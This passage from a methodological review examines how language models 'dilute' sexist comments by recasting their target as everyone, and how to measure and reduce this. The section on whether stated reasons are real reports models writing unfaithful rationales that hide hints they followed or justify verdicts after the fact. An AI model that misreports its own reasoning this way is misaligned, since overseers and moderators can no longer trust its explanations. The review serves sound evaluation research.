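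A model would therefore probably sort rationales into "widened" and "not widened" more accurately than into all five codes. People would still need to check a sample of its labels, because a model that dilutes comments itself may fail to flag a diluted rationale.

### The dilution rate in a worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model judges 200 sexist comments. Its rationales widen the target for 30 comments and keep it for the other 170. For simplicity, no rationale narrows or drops the target.

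| Target in the rationale | Comments | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Kept | 170 | 17 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 41 | 20.5% |

The dilution rate is the share of sexist comments whose rationale widens the target:

30 / 200 = 15%

With samples of this size, the 95% interval is about 11% to 21% for the dilution rate and 63% to 90% for the miss rate among widened comments. The gap between the 80% and 10% miss rates is still far too large to be chance. If the model had missed widened comments at the same rate as the others, it would have missed 3 of them instead of 24. The 21 extra misses are about half of all misses.

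We can't conclude that dilution caused those 21 misses. Perhaps 40 of the comments were implicit and the model struggled with all of them, whatever it wrote:

| Comments | Missed when widened | Missed when kept |
|---|---|---|
| 40 implicit | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| 160 explicit | No such rationales | 9 of 160 (6%) |

These figures add up to the same totals as before, but widening makes no difference to the error rate. The model missed 80% of the implicit comments whether or not it widened them, and most of the comments it widened happened to be implicit. Researchers can check for this by comparing implicit comments only with each other, but those comments may still differ in other ways that nobody recorded.

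The model could also reach the label "not sexist" first and then add the remark about both sexes as a justification, which would produce the same table.

In an identity swap, researchers would change only the group a comment names. They could compare "Women can't handle pressure" with "Immigrants can't handle pressure" and "Men can't handle pressure", and code the model's rationales for all three. If only the sentence about women led the model to write that everyone finds pressure hard, the difficulty of the sentence couldn't explain it. But the word "women" might still affect the rationale and the verdict separately, so this wouldn't show that one led to the other.

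### Why accuracy and similarity scores miss a changed target

In the worked example, the model widened the target of 30 comments and still gave the right verdict on 6 of them. An accuracy score counts those 6 as successes. It also counts the 24 misses with a diluted rationale the same as the 17 misses without one, so a second model that missed 41 comments without diluting any would get the same score.

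In *HARM*, a study of explanations for offensive posts, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) had four open models explain 30,899 posts under three conditions. The models saw only the post, the post and whether it was offensive, or both of these plus the group and stereotype involved. In one clear case, a model had the right label but named the wrong target. The post was a joke about painting a computer black to make it run faster, after which it stopped working. The joke relies on stereotypes about Black people. When Google's Gemma 3 saw only the text, it found nothing offensive and wrote that the post wasn't directed at any group in a harmful way. When given the label "offensive", it explained that the joke could be disrespectful to technical expertise.

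When models wrote explanations from the text alone, they also denied that there was a target in three other printed examples: jokes about paracetamol, Harvard admissions and a pastor. None of these jokes concerns women, and the study doesn't count such denials. These denials belong under "absent" rather than "widened" because the models failed to identify any group.

Similarity scores, which compare a rationale with a human-written one, can rank a diluted rationale above a correct one. Suppose the human version is "The comment assumes that women park worse than men". A diluted version, "The comment assumes that people park worse than they should", shares seven of the human version's nine words. A correct version, "It takes for granted that female drivers are bad at parking", shares only "that". Scores that compare meanings should do better, but BERTScore was unreliable in the 2024 study.

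Reward models can undervalue explanations that name a stereotype. Developers train these models to predict which answers people will prefer, and researchers also use them to grade explanations. Vecchi and colleagues compared explanations that named the stereotype with explanations based only on the "offensive" label. Human raters preferred the ones that named the stereotype for 59% of offensive posts. Two reward models scored them higher in only 28% and 23% of pairs, and language models acting as judges chose them in 11%.

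Vecchi and colleagues also rewrote some explanations by hand to make them milder. One original said a joke targets Ethiopians by implying they are thin and starving. The milder version mentions only "stereotypes about nationality and physical appearance", and its score from one reward model rose by 56%. The average rise was 37%. The researchers print four such pairs, none about women. The rewrites also removed harsh words as well as mentions of groups, so we can't tell which change raised the scores. Still, anyone who used such a model to grade explanations of sexism could favour those that leave women out.

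### Results from studies that coded rationales

Two studies have coded large numbers of rationales about subtle sexism. Neither counted remarks that a comment could apply to anyone, but both printed examples.

Aoyagui and colleagues collected 101 scenarios from online forums, such as a remark that women take a long time to shop. They asked each of 104 people about five or six scenarios, and asked four models, all now old, about every scenario three times.

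| Source | Valid answers | "Sexist" | "Not sexist" | "Depends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 307 | 53% | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-3 | 229 | 36% | 49% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | 303 | 52% | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 303 | 56% | 12% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 303 | 63% | 9% | 26% |

(The remaining answers took no position.)

Both people and models often described behaviour as rude but not sexist. One person wrote, "People are just rude sometimes", which fits the code "widened to all people". GPT-4 attributed one case, in which someone had ignored a partner, to "manners and professional etiquette". The study doesn't report how common these reasons were. It also has no gold labels, because the researchers chose scenarios that were open to interpretation, so some of the general readings may have been right.

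The table does limit how often dilution could have led to a "not sexist" answer, though. GPT-4 gave that answer only 37 times out of 303, so its limit is 12%. The limit for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 is 9%. Dilution could also have occurred in some of the "depends" answers.

The researchers coded whether each answer considered the victim, the accused person or the writer's own experience. The three newer models considered the victim in 82% to 95% of their answers, but the code doesn't show whether a model treated the victim as a woman, anyone of either sex, or people in general.

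The second study, *Are Compliments Bad Now?* (Lagos Rojas, Genç and colleagues, 2026), found no dilution that led to a miss, because the models missed nothing. The researchers recruited 141 people to judge short workplace dialogues, and excluded six people whose answers came from AI. Eight of the ten dialogues contained a gender microaggression, a subtle slight that people often dismiss as minor. The researchers adapted these eight from accounts on a website where people describe slights they have experienced. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, judged each dialogue ten times. The models affirmed that there was a microaggression in all 560 of their rationales for the eight dialogues. The human participants affirmed it in 81% of their 1,080 rationales and denied it in 13%.

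This is some evidence that dilution is rarer in newer models, but the task made dilution unlikely. The prompt defined microaggressions and explained that people often normalise them, which would discourage a model from calling a remark ordinary. Both people and models correctly rated the two control dialogues, which were neutral. Controls that were rude but not sexist would have been more informative, since a model that treated every unpleasant remark to a woman as sexist would have done just as well on the neutral ones.

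Lagos Rojas and colleagues observed that many of the models' rationales described harm in broad terms without connecting it to a particular person or group. Asked about feedback telling a woman to smile more, GPT-5 wrote that it "Focuses on gender stereotypes (smile/warmth) over performance, undermining credibility". This rationale mentions gender but not women, so it would count as "absent". GPT-5's verdict was still right, so leaving women out is evidently not enough to make a model miss sexism.

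A human participant gave the clearest example of treating the insult as one used for everyone. About a dialogue containing the word "bitch", the participant answered "probably yes" but added, "I call everyone a bitch too", and would have changed the answer if the speakers were friends. This comment shows how the participant uses the word, but not whether the speaker in the dialogue would say it to a man.

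### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A faithful rationale states what actually led the model to its verdict. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can write convincing but unfaithful rationales. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, yet their explanations defended the chosen answer and never mentioned its position.

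Later models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. Barez and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate the problem.

Barez and colleagues list four conditions for a faithful rationale, which are easier to follow with the parking example:

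- **Causal relevance:** each step matters. If the model would reach the same verdict after writing that men never misjudge tight spaces, the remark about both sexes was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the verdict depends on the stated reasoning, and isn't a conclusion that the model had already reached on other grounds.
- **Completeness:** the rationale includes every important cause. It would be incomplete if the model had cleared the comment mainly because it contained no slur.
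- **Soundness:** the reasoning is correct by the standards of the task.

Soundness is a less strict requirement for a rationale than the other criteria, because a model can reason badly and still describe its reasoning accurately. A rationale that treats a sexist insult as a remark about everyone might therefore be an accurate record of a mistake. If so, correcting the mistake should change the verdict. But if the model included that reading only to justify its verdict, removing it should make little difference.

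Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard for it and that current measures capture different things. Checking whether a model's answer was right doesn't show whether its reasoning was faithful either, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers.

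One cheap check is whether the rationale supports the verdict at all. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, measure how far an explanation *e* raises the odds of a verdict *a* over its opposite, ¬*a*, for a question *q*:

*C*(*e*) = log [ *P*(*a* | *q*, *e*) / *P*(¬*a* | *q*, *e*) ] − log [ *P*(*a* | *q*) / *P*(¬*a* | *q*) ]

Suppose a model gives "not sexist" a probability of 0.6 when its input is only the parking comment, and 0.9 when the input also includes the sentence about both sexes. The odds of "not sexist" rise from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6, so the score is log 6, or about 1.8 with natural logarithms. A score of zero would mean the sentence made no difference, and a negative score would mean it made "sexist" more likely.

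Zhao and Daumé tested three older families of models on spotting fake reviews. Between 62% and 86% of the explanations did not support the model's verdict more than the opposite verdict. In one example, GPT-4 cited a review's positive language as evidence both that the review was genuine and that it was fake.

In a test for dilution, a high score would show that the model treats "men and women both misjudge tight spaces" as a reason to clear the comment, although the sentence is logically irrelevant. It wouldn't show that the sentence produced the original verdict because, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains, reasoning that fits its conclusion perfectly may still be an explanation the model added afterwards.

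Rationales can still be useful evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that observers consistently predicted a model's behaviour better when they could read its explanations. This suggests checking a rationale against the model's other judgements. If a model says a comment is harmless because everyone finds pressure hard, a reader would expect it to clear "Immigrants can't handle pressure" as well. If the model flags that sentence, it isn't following its stated reason as a rule.

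### The edit test

The most direct way to test whether dilution causes the error is to change the widening sentence and see whether the verdict changes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) notes that this works only when the model writes its reasons before its verdict, so the test can't be used on replies like the one about anorexia. Researchers must also be able to edit the model's reasoning, which usually means using an open model.

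They would take a comment that the model missed, find the sentence that widens the target, and edit it. They would then delete everything after that point and let the model continue. The parking comment needs three versions:

| Edit | Text that the model continues from |
|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | "The comment criticises poor parking." |
| Correct the sentence | "The comment criticises poor parking. It adds that her husband should have parked for her." |
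| Neutral edit | "The comment criticises poor parking. That is a common error, and tight spaces catch out both men and women." |

The correction restores what the rationale left out without calling the comment sexist. A stronger correction, such as "The comment assumes that women are bad at parking", would nearly give away the answer, so a change in the verdict would prove little. A language model could draft the corrections if told to change as few words as possible, an instruction that *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) used for a similar purpose.

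The neutral edit changes the wording but keeps the widened target. It is needed because a model may change its verdict after any interruption, or because its answers vary between runs, which is also why researchers should run each version several times. They should also read the new text, since the model may rewrite the sentence about both sexes after it has been removed.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes the same kind of test formally. If a model answers a question *q* through steps *s*₁ to *sₙ*, and researchers replace step *k* with *s*′ₖ, the new answer is

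*a** = *f*(*q*, *s*₁, …, *s*′ₖ, *s**ₖ₊₁, …, *s**ₙ)

The model writes the starred steps again from scratch after the edit, because the old ones would still contain the conclusions it drew from the original sentence.

In the invented example, suppose the researchers edit the rationales for the 24 missed comments whose target the model widened. The correction changes 14 verdicts to "sexist", and the neutral edit changes 3. The difference, 11 comments or 46% of the 24, is the best estimate of how many misses the widening sentence caused. This is about half the estimate of 21 from simply comparing miss rates.

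The researchers should also try the reverse on the 153 comments in the same example where the model kept the target and gave the right verdict. They could insert a widening sentence into the rationale for each comment, then separately insert a true but irrelevant sentence instead, and compare how many verdicts change to "not sexist" in each case. This would show whether dilution can make the model miss a comment it would otherwise have caught.

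A changed verdict should also fit the new reasoning. *RFEval* (2026), which inserts opposing arguments into models' reasoning, counts a model as faithful only if the insertion changes its reasoning or answer and the two remain consistent. A model that then wrote "this implies that women are bad drivers" but still concluded "not sexist" would fail the consistency requirement. Researchers should count such cases separately, because a widened target no longer explains the error.

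### What to expect from editing

Jia and Mu's results suggest that the effect will depend on how difficult the comments are. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning and made it continue. On school mathematics, it followed the error to a wrong answer only 4% of the time, and usually ignored the error and gave the right answer. It followed the error 22% of the time on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and 41% on harder reasoning puzzles. A smaller DeepSeek model trained to reason at length was misled less often, and its results differed less between easy and hard tasks.

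Dilution is therefore more likely to affect the verdict on implicit comments, where the model's answer is less certain. If a comment contains a slur, the model might write that everyone gets insulted sometimes and still flag it. These experiments didn't involve sexism, though, and a mathematics problem has a definite answer that the model can reach in another way.

Editing text can also make written reasons look more important than they were. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text editing with a more direct method. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles that required looking up a chain of made-up facts. When they changed the text of one step, the final answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and instead replaced the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run in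 which the step had a different answer. This changed the final answer as predicted in only 76.9% of cases. The gap was largest on the easiest puzzles, at about 20 percentage points.

One possible reason is that a model responds to the edited text as it would to any other input, even if it hadn't relied on the original sentence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating results from text edits as upper bounds. On that advice, the 11 misses in the invented example would be the most that dilution caused.

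English and Italian need separate tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found that models' answers tend to depend more on their written reasoning in languages with less training data. The same diluted sentence might therefore cause more errors in Italian than in English, even if a model wrote it equally often in both.

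## What reduces dilution and what it costs

No published study seems to have counted diluted rationales before and after trying a remedy. Researchers have tested several methods that might help, but they measured recall, overall accuracy or people's opinions of the explanations.

Two easy options look unpromising. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex did little to help Hy4, the model with the largest gap in Wang and Song's identity swap. Asking only for a verdict removes the diluted rationale, and it raised recall on some measures in the 2024 study. But moderators then get no explanation, and the model may still misjudge the target without anyone noticing.

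### Context and retrieved knowledge

On its own, the comment "Today you are happy anorexic liar" gives a model no information about who the woman is or why people are discussing her. Crescenzi and colleagues tested two ways of supplying this background to Llama-3.1-8B. They first added the headline of the news story under which each ImplicIT-Mis comment had appeared. With English prompts, this raised recall on the Italian comments from 0.771 to 0.891, or about 134 more of the 1,120 comments. With Italian prompts, recall rose only from 0.838 to 0.865.

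They then tried retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of texts for passages related to the comment and adds them to the prompt. The three collections were Wikipedia, slang definitions from Wiktionary, and two academic books on misogyny (Kate Manne's *Down Girl* and the essay collection *Gender Hate Online*). The table shows recall and how often the program found something to add. The Italian comments also came with their headlines, and the prompts for them were in Italian.

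| Source of passages | Recall, Italian comments | Italian comments with a match | Recall, SBIC+ (English) | SBIC+ posts with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 | – | 0.966 | – |
| Wikipedia | 0.881 | 87.4% | 0.962 | 3.4% |
| Slang definitions | 0.916 | 9.7% | 0.806 | 57.1% |
| Feminist books | 0.923 | 29.6% | 0.723 | 40.8% |

The feminist books gave the best result in Italian and the worst in English, where the model missed about 570 more posts than without them. Crescenzi and colleagues suggest that the English posts, from SBIC+, take less outside knowledge to understand, since many are crude jokes or contain slurs. That would explain why the books didn't help in English, but not why they made the result so much worse.

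The retrieved passages may not be the main reason for these changes. Slang definitions raised Italian recall by 0.051, or about 57 comments, but the program found a definition for only about 109 comments. If the definitions alone caused the gain, the model must have missed more than half of those 109 without them, although it missed only 13.5% of Italian comments overall. The slang prompt also had different instructions and a different worked example, which could have made the model more likely to answer "yes". A fair comparison would use the new prompt without the definitions.

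Crescenzi and colleagues also had two of the paper's authors rate explanations for 100 texts in each language. The raters didn't know which system had written each explanation. An explanation scored 2 if it identified the implied assumption and had clear support, 1 if it was vague or incomplete, and 0 if it was unsupported or wrong. The paper calls this "faithfulness", but the score doesn't measure whether an explanation reports what led the model to its verdict. The raters also chose the explanation they preferred for each text.

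| Source of passages | Mean score, Italian | Preferred, Italian | Mean score, English | Preferred, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 21.5% | 1.345 | 46.0% |
| Wikipedia | 0.659 | 23.7% | 1.083 | 36.1% |
| Slang definitions | 0.765 | 25.5% | 1.304 | 50.0% |
| Feminist books | 0.925 | 40.8% | 1.360 | 53.8% |

The books clearly improved the Italian explanations, but they still averaged less than 1. In 61 of 200 Italian judgements, the raters rejected every explanation. In English, the raters slightly preferred explanations based on the books, even though using the books had cut recall by a quarter. A remedy can evidently improve explanations while making verdicts worse, so researchers need to measure both.

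In one Italian comment, someone told Elena Cecchettin, who had spoken publicly about her sister's murder by an ex-boyfriend, that silence was more dignified. Without retrieval, the model wrote that women are exploited to attract attention. When given a Wikipedia passage about the case, it correctly wrote that the comment portrays women who speak publicly about their suffering as undignified.

Crescenzi and colleagues then checked whether retrieval fixed errors from Muti and colleagues' seven classes, none of which is dilution. They looked only at texts where a retrieved passage had already produced a good or preferred explanation, so the check shows which errors retrieval can fix but not how often it fixes them.

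The headline is probably the most useful addition for reducing dilution. It can show that the target is a woman even when the comment's only clue is a feminine ending, and provide the context needed to judge whether a general reading is fair. But a model that has identified the target as a woman can still write that men do the same thing, and a headline wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

### Debate between personas

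Another approach is to have a model argue with itself. Alajmi and Pergola (2025), in *When in Doubt, Consult*, began with a small classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B. If it was confident about a comment, they accepted its verdict. Otherwise, they passed the comment to larger models for a debate:

1. A model plays six characters: a layperson, a linguist, a psychologist, a legal expert, a gender studies expert and someone who has experienced sexism. Each gives a verdict, a reason and a confidence score.
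2. The characters read each other's opinions. Each must agree or disagree with at least one other, reconsider the comment's intent and target, and either keep or change its verdict.
3. The model summarises the debate.
4. A different model acts as judge and gives the final verdict.

With six characters, this takes nine calls to a large model for every comment debated. The table shows macro-F1 for the yes-or-no question on EDOS and on EXIST 2025, a collection of English and Spanish tweets. Both datasets include harmless comments, so false alarms lower the score.

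| System | EDOS | EXIST 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a one-line prompt | 0.731 | 0.735 |
| Small classifier, ordinary training | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| Small classifier, improved training | 0.899 | 0.826 |
| Improved training plus debate | 0.921 | 0.839 |

The full system beat every earlier one that Alajmi and Pergola list for these two tests. Most of the improvement came from better training, which added 11.6 points on EDOS, while debate added 2.3. The training changes included using several datasets and giving more weight to rare kinds of comment.

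Results for particular kinds of sexism were less consistent. Debate raised the F1 score for "prejudiced discussion", which includes denying or excusing discrimination, from 0.541 to 0.848. For "animosity", which covers subtle stereotypes and backhanded compliments, the score rose from 0.563 to 0.663 when Qwen2.5-72B played the characters but fell to 0.519 when Llama-3.3-70B did. This inconsistency is a concern because stereotypes are among the easiest remarks to dilute.

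In principle, debate could catch dilution. If one character wrote that men also park badly, another could reply that the commenter brought up the driver's husband. But a single model plays all six characters, so if the model tends to dilute a comment, all six may dilute it. In both debates that Alajmi and Pergola print, every character kept its original verdict.

One of these debates was about a joke on Bill Gates's looks, which the classifier had wrongly flagged as sexist. All six characters called it harmless, and the judge agreed because the joke was about his appearance, not his gender. That was correct, but the same reasoning could excuse the anorexia comment, which also attacks someone's appearance.

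A persuasive but mistaken argument could also mislead the judge. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from language models of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. Reading a rationale for or against an answer shifted both sets of ratings, but the models were more easily swayed.

### Training on definitions and explanations

Researchers can also change a model's training data. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters*, added two kinds of material to the EDOS training data. For each of the five rarest categories of sexism, they gave GPT-4o the category's definition and a real comment, and asked it to write new comments of the same kind. They also had a model write analyses of the tone, context, stereotypes and intent of comments that a classifier had got wrong. They then trained classifiers on the comments with these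 analyses attached.

One such comment was "Thank you for all the women who are still sensible". According to its analysis, the compliment implies that most women aren't sensible. A diluted rationale leaves out this kind of implied assumption, so training models on such analyses might reduce dilution.

Khan and colleagues report gains of 1.5 points in macro-F1 on the yes-or-no question and 4.1 points on sorting sexist comments into 11 categories. The smaller gain came from the analyses, and the larger one from the definitions combined with a vote among three models. (The 1.5 is hard to reproduce, since their best yes-or-no score, 0.882, is only 0.7 points above the best earlier system they list.)

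The definitions didn't help the system decide whether a comment was sexist. It scored 0.878 when GPT-4o wrote extra comments without seeing the definitions and 0.877 when GPT-4o saw them. For the 11 categories, the definitions raised the score from 0.560 to 0.602. They seem to help a model tell one kind of sexism from another, but dilution concerns whether a comment is sexist at all.

Khan and colleagues also found that most of the classifier's errors had a stated probability above 0.9. This could be a problem for Alajmi and Pergola's method, which sends only low-confidence comments to a debate. Alajmi and Pergola adjusted their classifier's confidence scores to make them more accurate, but any comment it misjudges with high confidence will still skip the debate.

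Models can also be trained on preferences, by learning to favour one of two answers. *Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Riahi Samani, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to EDOS, and its version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.868 on the yes-or-no question. Despite the title, the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was a wrong one, so this training does not specifically discourage diluted rationales.

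Researchers could use the same method to target dilution directly, by pairing the rationale "the comment assumes women park worse than men" with "everyone misjudges tight spaces" and training the model to prefer the one about women. They would also need pairs in which the general reading is right, such as rationales for an insult to a bad driver that has nothing to do with the driver's sex.

### Naming the target before the verdict

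A more direct remedy is to make the model fill in a form before it gives a verdict. The idea goes back to Social Bias Frames, a format that Maarten Sap and colleagues introduced in 2020 for writing out what an offensive post implies. Each entry names a target group and the stereotype applied to it. For the parking comment, it might read:

- **Target group:** women
- **Implied stereotype:** are worse at parking than men

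Even if the form didn't change how the model judged comments, a diluted entry would have to put "people" or "men and women" in the first field, where a reviewer or a simple program could spot it.

*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) adds fields for how far a statement generalises, what type of trait it assigns and whether the stereotype is explicit. The first could help separate a remark about one woman from a remark about women, though the scheme is meant for writing replies to hate speech, not detecting it. *xList-Hate* (2026) replaces the single question "Is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones, including whether the text refers to a protected group, whether it generalises a negative trait to that group and whether the speaker endorses the view. A model that wrote "this affects everyone" would still have to answer the question about the protected group.

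*StereoDetect* (2025) uses a step-by-step prompt that first has the model check whether the text mentions a social group, and considers the label "stereotype" only if it does. This would work for "Women can't handle pressure". But "She must be on her period" doesn't name a group, so a model that followed the prompt literally would rule out "stereotype", even though the remark relies on an assumption about women. It would be better to start by asking whom the remark works against, whether or not it names them.

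A form meant to prevent dilution should also ask for the target and the stereotype before it asks whether the post is offensive. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write explanations based on Social Bias Frames, but their prompt made the model decide whether a post was offensive before naming the target. If the model wrongly decided that a post was harmless, it would have little reason to look for a target.

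These formats are promising, but none of the four studies compares how often rationales are diluted with and without them. In the closest test, Muti and colleagues (2024) asked for the text's implied assumption before the verdict, but included no separate field for the target, and got mixed results. A model can also name women as the target and still decide that the remark is harmless.

### Human reviewers and misleading explanations

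Platforms could rely on human moderators to catch diluted rationales. This works only if moderators notice when an explanation is wrong.

Calabrese and colleagues tested structured explanations with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, each of whom judged 2,400 posts. The explanations highlighted words in the post and labelled them, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison. The moderators worked slightly faster with these explanations, and 84% preferred them to generic ones. Some explanations were deliberately wrong, but these had no significant effect on the moderators' accuracy.

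One of the wrong explanations was for a post that called Muslim countries "full of terrorists" and also mentioned the writer's trans boyfriend. The explanation incorrectly identified the boyfriend as the target, but it still correctly classified the post as breaking the rules. A diluted rationale instead presents a sexist post as harmless, which none of the explanations in this experiment did.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer. They had 454 crowdworkers act as moderators for 30 posts, ten of them subtly toxic. One of these was "You mean your boyfriend coded it up in a week!", which implies that a woman couldn't have written the program herself. The workers saw no explanation, only the name of the target group, a full explanation written by GPT-3.5, or a full explanation written by experts.

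On the subtle posts, expert explanations raised workers' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and GPT-3.5's raised it by 2.4. GPT-3.5 explained only six of these ten posts correctly. It described one toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8% of the workers who saw this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. This is the best available evidence of how a diluted rationale might affect a moderator, but it comes from a single post that the researchers chose as an illustration.

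Showing workers only the target group didn't improve accuracy. It added about four seconds per post, as much as a full explanation did, and 56% of workers found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% for full explanations. Adding only "target: women" to a moderator's screen may therefore slow moderators down without helping them, because they also need to know what the post implies about women.

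Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested misleading explanations on a larger scale. They had GPT-3 generate arguments both that each of 100 tweets was hateful and that it wasn't, and showed them to people recruited online. Compared with people who saw no explanation, readers misjudged roughly 20% of the tweets, in both directions. Readers rated the arguments that hateful tweets weren't hateful at 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness on average, and at 2.79 when GPT-3 used step-by-step reasoning. A diluted rationale also proceeds by plausible steps, which may make it more convincing than a bare denial.

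Explanations can also help people notice a model's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with a model's answers. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer recovered from the error 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also saw its explanation. But readers can check an LSAT argument against the question, whereas a statement like "anorexia affects both men and women" is true, so it contains no factual error for them to notice.

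Showing moderators the case for both readings may be safer. Wang, Hee and colleagues found that this could reduce the risk of misleading people, and a newer experiment supports the idea. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the section of German criminal law that each one broke. Some participants saw one suggested section with a rationale, some saw arguments for and against several sections, and the rest had no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct section more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The benefit was clearest when the AI's mistake was plausible, as dilution usually is.

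People decided more slowly when shown both arguments than when shown a single correct suggestion. Sekwenz and colleagues also found that a single suggestion didn't improve the reasons people gave for their reports, and sometimes made them worse. A platform could limit the delay by showing both arguments only when the model's rationale mentions men, everyone or people in general.

### The cost of overcorrection

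The crudest remedy would be to tell a model that every insult to a woman is an insult to women. The model would stop diluting comments, but it would also flag many that aren't sexist. It might write, for example, that someone who calls Jane "so stupid" assumes women are unintelligent. Models already invent stereotypes sometimes, as when Llama3 read a remark about someone's choice of partners as a claim that women are emotional. A form that requires a stereotype in every entry would probably make this worse.

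ImplicIT-Mis and SBIC+ contain no harmless comments, so they can't show how often a model wrongly flags one. Every worked example in Crescenzi and colleagues' prompts was also misogynistic, and one of their results suggests that false alarms are a real concern. A Llama model with about 1 billion parameters reached a recall of 0.949 on the Italian comments with Wikipedia passages, higher than the 8-billion-parameter model reached with any source. The smaller model may simply have been more likely to answer "yes" to any comment.

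Sen and colleagues' 2022 study gives a better idea of the trade-off because it used both sexist and harmless tweets. After training on edited messages, the share of missed sexist tweets fell by 31 percentage points, but the share of harmless tweets flagged rose by 21 points. The table applies those changes to 1,000 comments, first with the proportion of sexist comments in EDOS and then with a proportion closer to that of ordinary social media.

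| Sexist comments per 1,000 | Extra sexist comments caught | Extra harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 74 | 160 |
| 10 | 3 | 208 |

When sexist comments are rare, even a modest rise in the false-positive rate can outweigh the benefit of catching more of them. Any remedy that makes a model more likely to flag comments as sexist has this problem, although the exact numbers won't carry over to other models, and Sen and colleagues tested only tweets with gendered words.

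False alarms can also come with convincing explanations. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a system that detects and explains hate speech in English, French and Greek, and tends to flag too much. Reviewers noticed that its explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was. They rated the content of explanations lower when the verdict was wrong, but those explanations could still be fluent. A user whose harmless post is removed may therefore get a well-written explanation that wrongly says the post expressed a stereotype.

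One way to limit overcorrection is to require evidence for either reading. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech in posts that combine text and images, uses three roles: a "prosecutor" that lists possible signs of hate, a "defender" that tries to rebut them, and a "judge" that decides. The defender must accept any plausible sign of hate that it can't rebut with explicit evidence. Under that rule, "men can have anorexia too" shouldn't count as a defence, because nothing in the comment supports a reading about men.

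The defender's instructions, however, tell it to consider whether the hatred is directed at individuals, which could encourage individualisation. For sexist comments, a better instruction would be to consider whether the wording, stereotype or context depends on the target being a woman. The model should also be able to answer "no target group" or "can't tell without context", and its worked examples should include rude comments that aren't sexist.

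Anyone who tests such a prompt should report the dilution rate on sexist comments alongside the false-positive rate on rude and harmless ones. A new prompt that cuts the dilution rate from 15% to 5% is probably worth using if false positives stay at 10%, but if they rise to 30%, the model has probably just become more likely to label any comment about a woman as sexist.
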